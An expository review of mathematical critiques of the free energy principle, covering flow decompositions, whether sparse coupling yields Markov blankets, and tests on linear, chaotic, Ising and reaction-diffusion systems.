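# Mathematical critiques of the free energy principle and its "particular physics"

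## The derivation under dispute and the mathematics it uses

The free energy principle (FEP) is the claim that anything that persists behind a certain kind of statistical boundary behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it about twenty years ago as an account of how brains process information. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gave it a more general form meant to cover any system that keeps its structure over time, and he and his co-authors have revised the mathematics several times since. The principle has a large following in theoretical neuroscience, where it supports models of perception, attention and decision-making. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that the yearly number of papers on it roughly doubled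 from 2013 to 2017 and again from 2017 to 2020. They also found few concrete examples that work through every step of the derivation for a specific, well-studied system.

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) gives the longest version of the derivation. Friston also tries to recover parts of quantum, statistical and classical mechanics there, and he says the introductory physics "is not rigorous" but is enough to convey the ideas. The dispute is about a much shorter argument in the monograph, which starts from an equation for noisy motion and ends with a statement about beliefs.

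### Noise, steady states and surprisal

The equation is

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is a list of numbers that gives the combined state of the system and its surroundings. The function f, called the flow, is the velocity the state would have without noise. The term ω is Gaussian noise that is independent from one instant to the next. The matrix Γ gives the strength of the noise, whose covariance is 2Γ.

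One example is a single variable x with a spring-like pull towards zero, so that dx/dt = −kx + ω. Without noise, x would move to zero and stay there, but the noise ω keeps it moving. Over a long enough time, the values x takes form a bell curve centred on zero. Its variance is Γ/k, so it increases in proportion to Γ and decreases as the pull gets stronger. This curve is the steady-state density p(x). If many copies of the system start from any set of values, their distribution also approaches p(x) and then stays the same, although each copy keeps moving.

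The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of this density, ℑ(x) = −ln p(x), so rare states have high surprisal. In the example, ℑ(x) is kx²/(2Γ) plus a constant, a parabola with its minimum at x = 0. Its slope is kx/Γ. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −kx, the pull the example started with, so the flow descends the gradient of surprisal.

With one variable there is nothing more to it. With two or more, the state can also circulate, and the general formula has a second term:

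f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x)

The symbol ∇ℑ stands for the gradient of surprisal, its slope in every direction. The Γ part of the flow runs down this gradient and exactly offsets the tendency of the noise to spread the distribution out. Q is an antisymmetric matrix (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign), so Q∇ℑ is always at right angles to the gradient. This part, called the solenoidal flow, carries the state along contours of equal probability and leaves the density unchanged. When it is present, probability keeps circulating and the process looks different run backwards, so the steady state is a nonequilibrium one.

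Friston calls this decomposition "the key result upon which most of this monograph rests". For simplicity, he takes Q and Γ to be constant, at least locally. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) point out that both matrices can change with x in nonlinear systems, and that the standard derivations also require Gaussian noise without memory. In linear systems, such as the spring, the matrices can always be taken as constant, and most of the critics' work concerns these systems.

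The formula by itself has nothing to do with life or inference. The flow and the noise determine the density, which in turn determines the surprisal, so surprisal is not an extra force. Saying that a system descends its surprisal means that it tends to drift back to where it usually is.

### Particles and their blankets

The FEP proper begins with sorting the variables into four groups: external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. In Friston's example of a bacterium, the internal states lie within the cell, the sensory states are those of its surface, the active states belong to the protein filaments just beneath the surface, and the external states are everything outside. Sensory and active states together form the blanket, b = (s, a). Internal states and their blanket make up a "particle", whose states, π = (b, μ), are called particular states, hence the "particular"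 in the monograph's title. Active and internal states are together called autonomous states because external states do not directly influence them.

Two different conditions express the idea that the blanket stands between inside and outside. Sparse coupling is a condition on the motion. It restricts what each part of the flow may depend on:

f_η(η, b), f_s(η, b), f_a(b, μ), f_μ(b, μ)

External states may move the blanket's sensory part but not its active part, internal states may move the active part but not the sensory part, and neither internal nor external states act on the other directly. The Markov blanket, a notion from the theory of Bayesian networks, is a condition on the steady-state density:

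p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

In words, an observer who knows the blanket's present state learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. The two conditions sound alike but are not equivalent.

Two matrices keep them apart. The Jacobian J holds the derivatives of the flow, so a zero in J means that one variable has no direct influence on the motion of another. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of surprisal, its curvature. For a Gaussian density, a zero in H means exactly that two variables are independent once one knows all the rest. Sparse coupling puts zeros in J, among them J_μη and J_ημ; a Markov blanket needs H_μη = 0. When Q and Γ are constant, differentiating the decomposition gives

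J = (Q − Γ)H

so the solenoidal matrix Q decides how the zeros of one relate to the zeros of the other. A small case makes the point. Let two variables each feel a pull of unit strength towards zero, with unit noise, and add a rotation of strength c: f₁ = −x₁ + cx₂ and f₂ = −cx₁ − x₂. The steady-state density is the same round bell curve for every c. Each variable constantly pushes the other, so J has non-zero entries off its diagonal, and yet the present value of x₁ is no guide at all to the present value of x₂.

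### Free energy

Bayesian inference supplies the other half of the argument. Given the state of the blanket, the density p(η | b) says how probable each external state is. A Bayesian would call it the posterior, the correct belief about hidden causes after seeing the data. The variational density q is a stand-in for it, a distribution over external states whose shape depends on the internal states. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D[q ‖ p], measures how far q is from its target: it averages the logarithm of the ratio q/p under q, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Variational free energy adds this mismatch to surprisal:

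F = ℑ(π) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

The second term is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. Statisticians use F because the surprisal of data often can't be computed, as that requires a sum over every hidden cause, whereas F is feasible to compute with a well-chosen q. In statistics, surprisal measures how badly a model accounts for the data, and adjusting q to lower F improves the belief. The monograph contains one version with ℑ(π), which Friston calls particular free energy, and another with the surprisal of the blanket alone, ℑ(b), for which he keeps the name variational free energy.

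*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) uses a thermometer to show what q is supposed to be. The external state is the air temperature, and the internal state is the height of the mercury column. Between them are the sensory state, which is the bulb's temperature, and the active state, which is the mercury's volume. For any given state of the bulb, there is an expected column height and a probability distribution over air temperatures. If that distribution is written as a function of the expected height, the height of the column represents a distribution over air temperatures.

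### The argument in six steps

With these pieces in hand the derivation is short.

1. A steady state exists. This is an assumption, and it stands in for the idea that the system persists. Together with the conditions on noise and on Q and Γ, it gives f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ.

2. A Markov blanket exists. The later versions assume this too, on the ground that a thing without a blanket would not be distinct from its surroundings. Sparse coupling has to hold as well.

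3. Some solenoidal terms vanish. In general Q can link any variable to any other, so the flow of the internal states might contain a term that depends on the slope of surprisal in the sensory direction. The argument cannot proceed with such terms in place. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, let Q act only within each group "to keep things simple". Friston and colleagues later argued that sparse coupling and a blanket, with some further independencies, rule out solenoidal links between the autonomous states and the rest. Aguilera and colleagues list the step among the assumptions, which is the safer way to read it.

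4. The motion of the autonomous states becomes a descent on the surprisal of the particle. This is a calculation. Sparse coupling keeps η out of the flow of the autonomous states α = (a, μ), so averaging that flow over external states, with b and μ fixed, does not alter it. The same average turns the slope of ℑ(η, π) into the slope of ℑ(π), and slopes in the η direction average to zero. What remains is f_α(π) = (Q_αα − Γ_αα)∇_αℑ(π).

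5. Free energy replaces surprisal. The swap is harmless if q equals p(η | b), because then F and ℑ(π) are the same number, or if the divergence between them is constant, because then their slopes agree. In 2013 Friston stated as a lemma that a suitable q exists. In the monograph he first secures the result by definition, setting q equal to p(η | b), and grants that a reader could call this a mathematical "sleight of hand". He then gives an approximate version in which q is Gaussian. The status of the step thus varies from a claimed theorem to a stipulation.

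6. Internal states encode beliefs about external states. This is an interpretation, though one with a mathematical requirement. The later papers pair the most likely internal state for each blanket state with the most likely external state, and for that they need a well-behaved map from one to the other. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, an engineer's sympathetic restatement of the theory, concedes that this reading is "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

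The derivation does not rely on the word "belief" until step 5. Someone could accept the first four steps for a particular system and conclude only that its internal and active states drift towards their usual configurations. The claim that the system infers anything depends on what q is, which variable sets it, and whether that variable actually moves according to the free energy gradient.

### Which version, which critics

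The versions differ on those matters. Friston presented the 2013 argument as a "heuristic proof". He reasoned that short-range forces make a blanket almost inevitable, since distant parts of a system cannot affect one another, and he wrote the blanket into the equations of motion as sparse coupling. The current values of the internal states set the variational density. In *Cognitive Dynamics* (2014), Friston, Sengupta and Auletta kept the claim that internal states represent external ones probabilistically, but moved the mathematics to generalised coordinates, which describe a state by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on.

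The 2019 monograph defines the blanket by conditional independence. It also changes what carries the belief: in place of the actual internal state, Friston uses the most likely internal state given the blanket, μ(b). Parr and colleagues gave a compact version of the same argument. In the 2021 reply to their critics, Friston and colleagues added that the principle applies only to blankets that arise under sparse coupling, and acknowledged that early formulations had not made this explicit. (A later reformulation works with whole paths instead of a steady-state density.)

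Biehl and colleagues mainly criticize the 2013 argument and extend their objections to the 2014 one. They make narrower points about the 2019 papers, including a technical error and a difficulty of interpretation. They regard the switch to μ(b) as producing "a different proposal", to which their main objections do not apply. Aguilera and colleagues criticize that later proposal as it stood between 2019 and 2021. They test it on linear systems with weak coupling, reasoning that if an argument fails in the simplest case, it is unlikely to work in a more complicated one. They had already read the 2021 reply, so it cannot serve as an answer to their critique.

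Much research does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Many modellers assume an agent that minimises free energy, write down its beliefs and its model of the world, and compare the resulting behaviour with that of a person or an animal. Biehl and colleagues state that their objections do not affect this work, since it never tries to show that such agents must emerge from physics. De Vries, who wants to build robots this way, tells readers that they may take the principle as given and skip the derivation. Aguilera and colleagues agree that such theories do not depend entirely on the mathematical core, but add that the theories draw much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it.

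## Does the absence of direct coupling create a Markov blanket?

When Friston moved from sparse coupling to conditional independence as the definition of the blanket, he claimed in an appendix to the monograph that the first implies the second. Biehl and colleagues treated them as separate conditions and gave each a number. In a linear system, where the steady-state density is Gaussian, they are:

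- Condition 1, sparse coupling: J_ημ = J_μη = J_aη = J_sμ = 0.
- Condition 2, conditional independence of η and μ given b: H_ημ = 0.

Their Observation 1 is that neither condition implies the other, and they prove it with a counterexample in each direction. The rotating pair of variables described earlier, with x₁ as external and x₂ as internal, is a counterexample in one direction. The other direction matters more because the derivation relied on it.

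### An example with three variables

As an illustration, take one blanket variable b that drives both sides, with independent noise on each variable and Γ = 1:

db/dt = −b + ω_b

dη/dt = −η + cb + ω_η

dμ/dt = −μ + cb + ω_μ

Neither η nor μ acts on the other or on b, so Condition 1 holds whether b counts as sensory or active.

The steady state takes three lines to work out. The pull towards zero shrinks each variance and covariance, while noise or coupling feeds it, and at the steady state the two effects balance:

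2 var(b) = 2, so var(b) = 1

2 cov(b, η) = c var(b), so cov(b, η) = c/2, and the same for μ

2 cov(η, μ) = c cov(b, μ) + c cov(b, η), so cov(η, μ) = c²/2

Conditioning on b removes (c/2)² = c²/4 from the covariance between η and μ, which is half of it. Given b, η and μ each have variance 1 + c²/4 and their covariance is c²/4, so their correlation is c²/(4 + c²). For c = 1, conditioning on b lowers the correlation from 0.33 to 0.2, but a Markov blanket requires it to be zero.

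The leftover correlation comes from b's past. Apart from its own noise, η is a running average of b's values, weighted toward recent ones, and μ contains the same average. The present value of b accounts for only half the variance of that average, and η and μ share the rest. Similarly, the water levels of two ponds fed by the same stream both depend on last week's rain, so one level helps predict the other even when the stream's current flow is known.

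In this system, b influences μ and η, which influence neither b nor each other, so the process looks different when run backwards and Q cannot be zero. Here Q_μb = Q_ηb = c/2. Q_μb links an internal state to a sensory one if b counts as sensory, and Q_ηb links an external state to an active one if b counts as active. The defenders' later conditions exclude both links.

### The solenoidal terms that went missing

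Solenoidal terms also complicate the descent on surprisal. With all of them kept, averaging over external states gives, for the flow of the internal ones,

f_μ(π) = Q_μs∇_sℑ(π) + Q_μa∇_aℑ(π) + (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)∇_μℑ(π)

and a similar line for the active ones. In 2013 Friston kept only the last term. In the monograph he restored the term in Q_μa but still left out the one in Q_μs. Biehl and colleagues show by counterexample that neither shortened form holds in general, even for a system that meets Conditions 1 and 2 together. This is their Observation 2. The missing terms vanish only if one assumes that they do.

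Changing the example shows how large the error can be. If b is counted as sensory, c = 1, and the link from b to η is cut, then the external state is independent of all the others. Both conditions hold trivially, but Q_μs is still ½. The true internal flow is −μ + s, whereas the shortened formula gives −0.8μ + 0.4s, which understates the sensory state's effect on the internal state by 60%.

One way out is to assume the awkward terms away from the start. The monograph also contains this option, which Biehl and colleagues call Condition 3: Q may act within each group and between sensory and active states, and nowhere else. In their 2019 paper Parr, Da Costa and Friston adopted it together with Condition 1, and dropped the sensory-active link as well. Observation 3 concerns the price. If Q acts only within groups, then

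J_sμ = (Q_ss − Γ_ss)H_sμ and J_μs = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)H_μs

Both brackets are invertible. An antisymmetric matrix contributes nothing to vᵀ(Q − Γ)v, so this quantity equals −vᵀΓv, which is negative for every non-zero v, and no such v can be sent to zero. H is symmetric, so J_sμ and J_μs must vanish together. Any influence between two groups is therefore mutual or absent. Sparse coupling forbids internal states from moving sensory ones, and it follows that sensory states cannot directly move internal ones. By the same reasoning, active states cannot directly move external ones. What is left is a chain:

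η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ

Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still good names for the two middle links, since the "sensory" link affects the interior only through the "active" one.

Their statement of Observation 3 is slightly too broad. Condition 3 allows a non-zero Q_sa, which adds a term Q_saH_aμ to J_sμ. This term can cancel the one containing H_sμ, making J_sμ zero while H_sμ and J_μs are non-zero. The chain does follow if Q_sa is also zero, as it is in the paper by Parr and his co-authors, so their criticism of that paper still applies.

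### The 2021 reply

Friston and colleagues accept Observation 1 as "generally true" but reply that the principle applies only to systems in which Condition 2 holds under Condition 1. They say that blankets without sparse coupling are products of fine-tuning, and that the critics' examples don't violate the assumptions of the free energy lemma.

Adding premises to a theorem is logically unobjectionable, but the restriction weakens the original claim. In 2013, a Markov blanket was supposed to follow almost automatically from short-range forces. Since 2021, researchers have had to establish it for each system, and the three-variable example doesn't have one even though its inside and outside are not directly coupled.

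The reply also contains a constructive result, under the heading "Observation One". Write α for the autonomous states (a, μ), and suppose that Q has no entries linking them to external or sensory states. Two lines then suffice:

J_αη = (Q_αα − Γ_αα)H_αη = 0, by sparse coupling

Q_αα − Γ_αα is invertible, so H_αη = 0

H_αη = 0 implies H_μη = 0, so there is a Markov blanket. It also implies H_aη = 0, and the same argument applied to the influence of μ on (η, s) gives H_sμ = 0. Friston and colleagues add these last two independencies as assumptions, but in the linear case they follow from the calculation. So the absence of direct coupling does create a blanket, provided that no solenoidal flow links the autonomous states to the rest. The three-variable example violates this condition because of the term c/2.

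Friston and colleagues claim more than sufficiency, describing these solenoidal terms as "precluded" once a blanket emerges under sparse coupling. Part of their reasoning is that J can have a zero in every row only if H does too. The three-variable example contradicts this, because every row of its J contains a zero but no entry of its H is zero.

Even with all the extra independencies, the terms need not vanish. Suppose each group has one variable and Γ = 1. H has ones on its diagonal, ½ between neighbours in the order η, s, a, μ, and zeros elsewhere. Q has Q_sa = 1, Q_sμ = Q_ηa = −½ and Q_ημ = ¼, with the other two links zero. Then (Q − Γ)H has every zero that sparse coupling requires, although all four "precluded" terms are present. This works only when the numbers are in exact proportion, so Friston and colleagues could fairly call it another case of fine-tuning. But it shows that a blanket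 under sparse coupling does not guarantee that these terms vanish, so their vanishing is an assumption.

The reply deals with Observation 3 by treating the chain as a special case of a general form with two solenoidal links between groups, Q_ηs and Q_aμ. The chain results when both are zero. Friston and colleagues think the chain may be ubiquitous where forces are short-range, as in their bacterium. In other systems, they say, the two links may be common. Oscillation between the surroundings and an eardrum would be an example of the first link, and the pacemaker circuits behind breathing would be an example of the second.

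With those links present, the direct routes that Biehl and colleagues missed do reappear:

J_μs = Q_μaH_as and J_ηa = Q_ηsH_sa

Sensory states can now act on internal ones, but only if internal and active states circulate together. Both routes also depend on H_sa, the conditional dependence between sensory and active states. The exchange between those two groups depends on it too, since J_sa = (Q_ss − Γ_ss)H_sa and J_as = (Q_aa − Γ_aa)H_as. With one variable in each group and equal noise, J_sa and J_as are equal, so the reply's general form excludes a sensor that drives a motor without the motor affecting the sensor equally strongly.

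### How common are such systems?

Aguilera and colleagues asked how much of the space of linear systems these requirements leave. They write J = −I + C, so that each variable decays at unit rate and the matrix C holds the couplings, give every variable the same noise strength Γ = ς²I, and expand H and Q in powers of C. Under sparse coupling, H_ημ is zero at first order. At second order it is

H_ημ ≈ −(1/4ς²)(C_ηs C_μsᵀ + C_ηa C_μaᵀ)

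Each product is a blanket variable's influence on the outside times its influence on the inside. In the three-variable example, which is the simplest case, the formula gives −c²/4 and the exact value is −(c²/4)/(1 + c²/2). A blanket variable that drives both sides therefore prevents a Markov blanket, unless contributions from different variables happen to cancel.

Aguilera and colleagues grant that the condition can hold approximately when couplings are very weak, but in the example this is because the inside and outside barely depend on each other in the first place. With c = 0.1, the correlation between them is only 0.005 before conditioning on b and 0.0025 after. The blanket variable accounts for only half the covariance between inside and outside, as it does at every value of c.

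Two arrangements avoid conditional dependence between internal and external states at second order. One is the chain, and the other is a circular loop in which external states drive sensory ones, sensory drive internal, internal drive active, and active drive external. In the loop, no blanket variable drives both internal and external states. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger coupling to restore the dependence in general, because influences travel round the loop, with perfectly symmetric coupling as the exception. Another exception is a ring of four single variables with equal couplings of strength g. There, H is exactly (I − (C + Cᵀ)/2)/ς² for any g between 0 and 1, and its entry for η and μ is zero. This one-way cycle of perception and action therefore has an exact blanket, but it requires all four couplings to be equal.

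So a blanket by itself does not force symmetry. The restriction on Q does. At first order,

Q ≈ (ς²/2)(C − Cᵀ)

which measures how far each influence differs from its return influence. Between external and active states there is no return influence, because sparse coupling sets C_aη to zero. Hence Q_ηa ≈ (ς²/2)C_ηa, and the only way to remove the solenoidal term is to remove the action of active states on external ones. The same goes for Q_μs and the action of sensory states on internal ones. Between neighbours such as η and s, a block-diagonal Q (one that acts only within groups) requires C_ηs = C_sηᵀ, so that each side affects the other equally. The result is the chain again, now with balanced exchange at every link. Such a system can still be out of equilibrium, but only through circulation inside a group, never through the traffic between groups.

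Aguilera and colleagues regard this as a serious restriction for a theory about living things, because organisms treat inside and outside differently and use asymmetric exchange to regulate the matter and energy that pass between them. The weaker form in the 2021 reply allows one-way influence between the surroundings and the sensory states, and between internal and active states, but it still requires balanced exchange between sensory and active states. When coupling is weak, the direct routes from s to μ and from a to η remain only as products of two small quantities. Aguilera and colleagues say that either version of the restriction raises similar problems for their argument, and the algebra supports this.

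The free energy reading may not need so strict a Q. *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022) argues that in simple linear systems with a blanket, solenoidal coupling does not always stop the flow from pointing along free energy gradients. This would widen the class of admissible systems, but the argument assumes the blanket rather than deriving it.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to Aguilera and colleagues with a condition that needs no expansion. Suppose internal states have no direct influence on external ones, so J_ημ = 0. Writing out that entry of (Q − Γ)H and solving for H_ημ shows that H_ημ = 0 if and only if

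Q_ηs H_sμ + Q_ηa H_aμ + Q_ημ H_μμ = 0

The condition is exact for linear systems at any coupling strength. In the three-variable example with c = 1, the sum reduces to Q_ηbH_bμ = ½ × (−⅓) = −1/6, so there is no blanket. Heins and Da Costa also show that if Q does not link autonomous states to the others, the condition reduces to Q_ηsH_sμ = 0. They present this as a remaining constraint, but by the two-line argument above, H_sμ is zero whenever sparse coupling holds in full, so the constraint is then satisfied automatically.

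Heins and Da Costa agree with the critics that causal coupling has no straightforward relationship to conditional independence in general. They disagree about how rare the systems are in which the absence of direct coupling does create a Markov blanket. The answer depends on what one assumes about how the matrix J is distributed across real systems. If the couplings were independent random numbers, an exact equation among them would almost never hold, and Aguilera and colleagues would be right to call the admissible region very narrow. But real couplings have structure. If each component interacts with only a few neighbours, most entries of Q and H may be zero, and every term in the sum can vanish without any tuning. Heins and Da Costa develop this possibility for systems with many dimensions. They acknowledge that it rests on prior assumptions about real systems, and they leave it to future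 work to check whether realistic models satisfy those assumptions.

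## Blankets and steady states in nonlinear systems

Friston replied to the linear results in a 2022 comment, *Very particular*. According to Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, he objected that linear dynamics and thermodynamic equilibrium describe living systems poorly. The objection about equilibrium does not apply, because the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues had studied were out of equilibrium. The objection about linearity is fair, because a stable linear system drifts back to a single resting point and organisms do much more. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted the critics' mathematics as largely correct but answered that "linear systems are not interesting".

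This reply helps the principle only if Markov blankets are more common in nonlinear systems than in linear ones, and that needs a separate argument.

### The sparse coupling conjecture

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, had already proposed one. Their sparse coupling conjecture concerns systems that are nonlinear and have sufficiently many dimensions. In such systems, it says, two variables u and v are independent given all the others whenever at least one of them has no direct influence on the other:

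J_uv J_vu = 0 implies H_uv = 0

The argument starts from J_uv, a sum of many terms, one of which is −Γ_u H_uv. If J_uv is zero at every state, then either each term is zero or some of them cancel. Terms can cancel at every state only if their functional forms match exactly. Friston and his co-authors grant that cancellation is the norm in linear systems, but conjecture that it becomes vanishingly rare in large nonlinear ones. Without cancellation, Γ_u H_uv must be zero, and since Γ_u is not zero, H_uv must be zero.

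However, cancellation need not be a coincidence. In the three-variable example with c = 1, J_ημ is the sum of −ΓH_ημ = 1/6 and Q_ηbH_bμ = −1/6. These terms must add up to zero because the equations of motion give μ no influence on η and also determine Q and H. The same holds in nonlinear systems. Cancellation would be rare if one drew Q and H at random, but then zeros in J would be rare too.

Heins and Da Costa looked for a condition under which the conjecture holds. In nonlinear systems Q can vary with the state, and the decomposition of the flow then needs a correction term:

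f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ − Λ, with Λ_i = Σ_j ∂Q_ij/∂x_j when Γ is constant

A small example shows what Λ does. Take two variables whose steady-state density is a round bell curve with unit variance, set Γ = 1, and let Q₁₂ = cx₂. The flow is

f₁ = −x₁ + cx₂² − c and f₂ = −x₂ − cx₁x₂

At the peak of the density, where x₁ = x₂ = 0, the slope of surprisal is zero, yet the state moves with speed c. So the slope of surprisal no longer determines the motion, even together with the values of Q and Γ at that point.

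Differentiating this flow adds derivatives of Q to the Jacobian. If the solenoidal link between s and η depends on μ, for example, internal states can influence sensory ones even though H_sμ is zero. Heins and Da Costa exclude such cases by requiring that the solenoidal coupling between two variables not depend on a third, which they call a locality condition. Then J_sμ = (Q_ss − Γ_ss)H_sμ, as in the linear case, and sparse coupling makes H_sμ zero. They find the condition plausible where interactions are short-range, as between neighbouring cells.

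Their derivation assumes a Gaussian density, a constant diagonal Γ, and a blanket between η and μ that is already in place. It can do without the Gaussian density and the ready-made blanket. Suppose that Q has no entries linking the autonomous states α to the others, and that Q_αα does not depend on η. Differentiating the flow of α with respect to η then gives

0 = (Q_αα − Γ_αα)H_αη

so H_αη is zero at every state, and there is a blanket whatever the shape of the density. Locality therefore does its job. But the argument still needs the solenoidal links between autonomous states and the rest to be absent, just as in linear systems, and nonlinearity gives no reason to expect that.

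### What high dimension proves

The other half of the conjecture is about size. *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) starts from Heins and Da Costa's exact condition for linear systems. For one external variable η and one internal variable μ, it sums the products Q_ηtH_tμ over the other n − 1 variables t. This sum, which it calls the blanket index, must be zero for there to be a blanket.

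He then treats the products as independent random numbers with mean zero and size at most h. The index can be no larger than h(n − 1), and a standard bound on averages gives

P(|index| / h(n − 1) > ε) < 2 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With 1,000 products, the chance that the index exceeds a tenth of its maximum is below 1.4%. Sakthivadivel concludes that almost all large systems of this kind have a "weak" Markov blanket, meaning a small index, and that blankets strengthen as dimension increases.

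The theorem limits the index only relative to its maximum, as he acknowledges, while a blanket requires the index itself to be zero. If each product is h or −h at random, the index is typically about 32h with 1,000 products and 316h with 100,000. The index grows tenfold even though it falls from 3% to 0.3% of its maximum. Local coupling doesn't make the inference valid. Adding a million unrelated variables to the blanket in the earlier three-variable example reduces the ratio of the index to its maximum to a millionth or less, but the correlation between inside and outside, given the blanket, stays at 0.2.

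Heins and Da Costa suggest that local interactions may make the products themselves exactly zero in large systems. This works for an internal and an external variable that are far apart, but is least convincing next to the boundary, where both have the same blanket variables as neighbours.

Sakthivadivel also gives a physical argument for weakening the definition. Organisms constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so exact separation would be unrealistic, and on a slow enough timescale the fast exchanges should average out. He uses this to justify the mean of zero, but he sketches the step without proving it. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), written from the proponents' side, makes the much stronger claim that the probability of finding a blanket "tends to one" as systems grow. The theorem does not establish this for blankets in the ordinary sense.

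### Coupled chaos and small magnets

Friston, Heins and their co-authors also worked through a chaotic example, in which two Lorenz systems are coupled through their first variables. The Lorenz system consists of three equations, originally a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid, whose solutions wander around a butterfly-shaped set without repeating. The two first variables form the blanket. The remaining pair of variables in one system are the internal states, and the remaining pair in the other are the external states.

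The steady-state density of coupled Lorenz systems has no simple formula, so the paper replaces it with a Gaussian. It fits a simplified flow to the Lorenz flow at a grid of sample points, with the noise fixed in advance, and reads the conditional independencies off the resulting Hessian. The entries linking internal and external states are zero, so the approximation has a Markov blanket. For a single Lorenz system, the simplified flow differs from the original in all three dimensions, although its attracting set has a similar dimension (2.48 against 2.43). The paper explicitly does not claim a blanket for the original system, coupled or not.

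Aguilera and colleagues, including Poc-López and Heins, then examined the unapproximated density. They ran 10⁷ noise-free trajectories from random starting points and sorted the results into a histogram with 25 bins for each of the six variables. They used it to estimate the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the inside carries about the outside once the blanket is known, and is zero only if there is a blanket. The estimate was clearly above zero for the coupled pair. The histogram has about 24 cells per trajectory, which can inflate such estimates, but an uncoupled pair analysed in the same way gave a value near zero.

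The equations have the same form in both papers, but the printed coupling parameter is −½ in the 2021 paper and 0.5 in the 2022 one. The negative value pulls the first variables together, and the positive value pushes them apart. This difference is unlikely to make the blanket hold, because according to the 2021 paper, its version has a solution in which the two systems move in exact synchrony. The outside can then be inferred completely from the inside, but not from the blanket's present value alone.

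Aguilera and colleagues also tested a kinetic Ising model, a network of six units ("spins") that take the value +1 or −1. At each step one spin updates at random, with probabilities that depend on the spins connected to it. No connection directly links the inside to the outside. The network has only 64 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the steady-state distribution exactly, without sampling error.

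When connections are equally strong in both directions, the network settles into equilibrium. Its energy is then the sum of one term that depends on the inside and the blanket and another that depends on the outside and the blanket, so the probability factorises and the blanket is exact. The blanket failed when connections were random and unequal. Across 10⁴ configurations for each setting, the conditional mutual information tended to rise with entropy production, a measure of how different the process looks when run backwards. The effect was strongest around the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. Moving away from equilibrium therefore made blankets harder to find, which counts against the reply in *Very particular*.

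However, both tests have only six variables, and the conjecture is about large systems. Aguilera and his co-authors acknowledge this, but they also call it speculation to claim that high dimension guarantees blankets.

### Self-replicating chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a much larger system, in which two reacting chemicals diffuse across a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, giving about two million variables. One chemical, the substrate, feeds production of the other, the activator. The activator gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die.

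Pearson summarised the interior of each spot by the average activator concentration in its core, and the exterior by the average in a ring just outside its boundary. He estimated the mutual information between the two averages from 96,315 observations of spots in one long run, and reported it in nats (natural-logarithm units). The table also gives the correlation that would produce the same mutual information if the variables were Gaussian.

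| Known about the boundary | Interior–exterior dependence (nats) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flux of both chemicals across it | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentration of both chemicals on it | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Knowing the flux made the dependence 73% stronger. This happens because a diffusive flux depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside, which makes it a joint effect of the two, or what statisticians call a collider. Similarly, two dice are independent, but if the first is known to show two more than the second, a five on the first means a three on the second.

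A defender of the principle could reasonably argue that a flux is a poor candidate for a blanket. The boundary concentration is a better candidate because it is itself a state, but conditioning on it removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

Pearson then tried thicker boundaries. He measured the dependence between a spot's interior and a shell beyond a surrounding band, given the flux and average concentrations within the band. The dependence fell from 0.173 nats with no band to 0.092 with a band of 8 pixels, 0.032 with 16, and zero within estimation error with 24, slightly more than a spot's radius of about 21. Because diffusion is local, influence between the interior and the shell has to pass through the band, which takes time. A thick band therefore retains information about recent exchanges that the concentration at a thin boundary has lost.

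But screening by a thick band is a property of the chemical field and has little to do with the spots being organism-like. Pearson placed disks of the same size where there was no spot, and a band of 16 pixels was enough to screen them.

Averaging can discard information about the interior and exterior but cannot add any, so if the averages are dependent given certain facts about the boundary, the full interior and exterior are at least as dependent given the same facts. This assumes that the measured regions are fixed independently of the concentrations, which Pearson calls reasonable but unverified. He also reduced the boundary to a few numbers, and a complete description of it might make the interior and exterior conditionally independent where those numbers did not. The thick band succeeded only for the averages, so finer details of the interior and exterior may still be dependent. The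 simulation also has no noise, whereas the principle assumes noisy motion.

### What a steady state asks of a living thing

All these tests presuppose a probability density that no longer changes. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, explain why the theory needs one. A thing defined by the conditional independencies of a changing density might exist only for an instant, so they require the density to stay constant over the timescale on which the thing exists.

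A steady state allows cycles (such as a heartbeat), chaos and long detours, as long as the system keeps returning to its characteristic states. Irreversible change is a problem, because the distribution over a mortal organism's states eventually settles into one in which the organism is dead. Adding age as a variable does not solve this, since age never returns to an earlier value.

The natural defence is that the steady state is an approximation that holds between birth and death. This can work for death. If a system dies when it enters certain lethal states, the distribution of states among survivors can stay constant, and the decomposition of the flow then has an error proportional to the death rate. The error is small when death is rare, except near the lethal states, where the survivors' surprisal rises steeply but the dynamics need not push the organism back.

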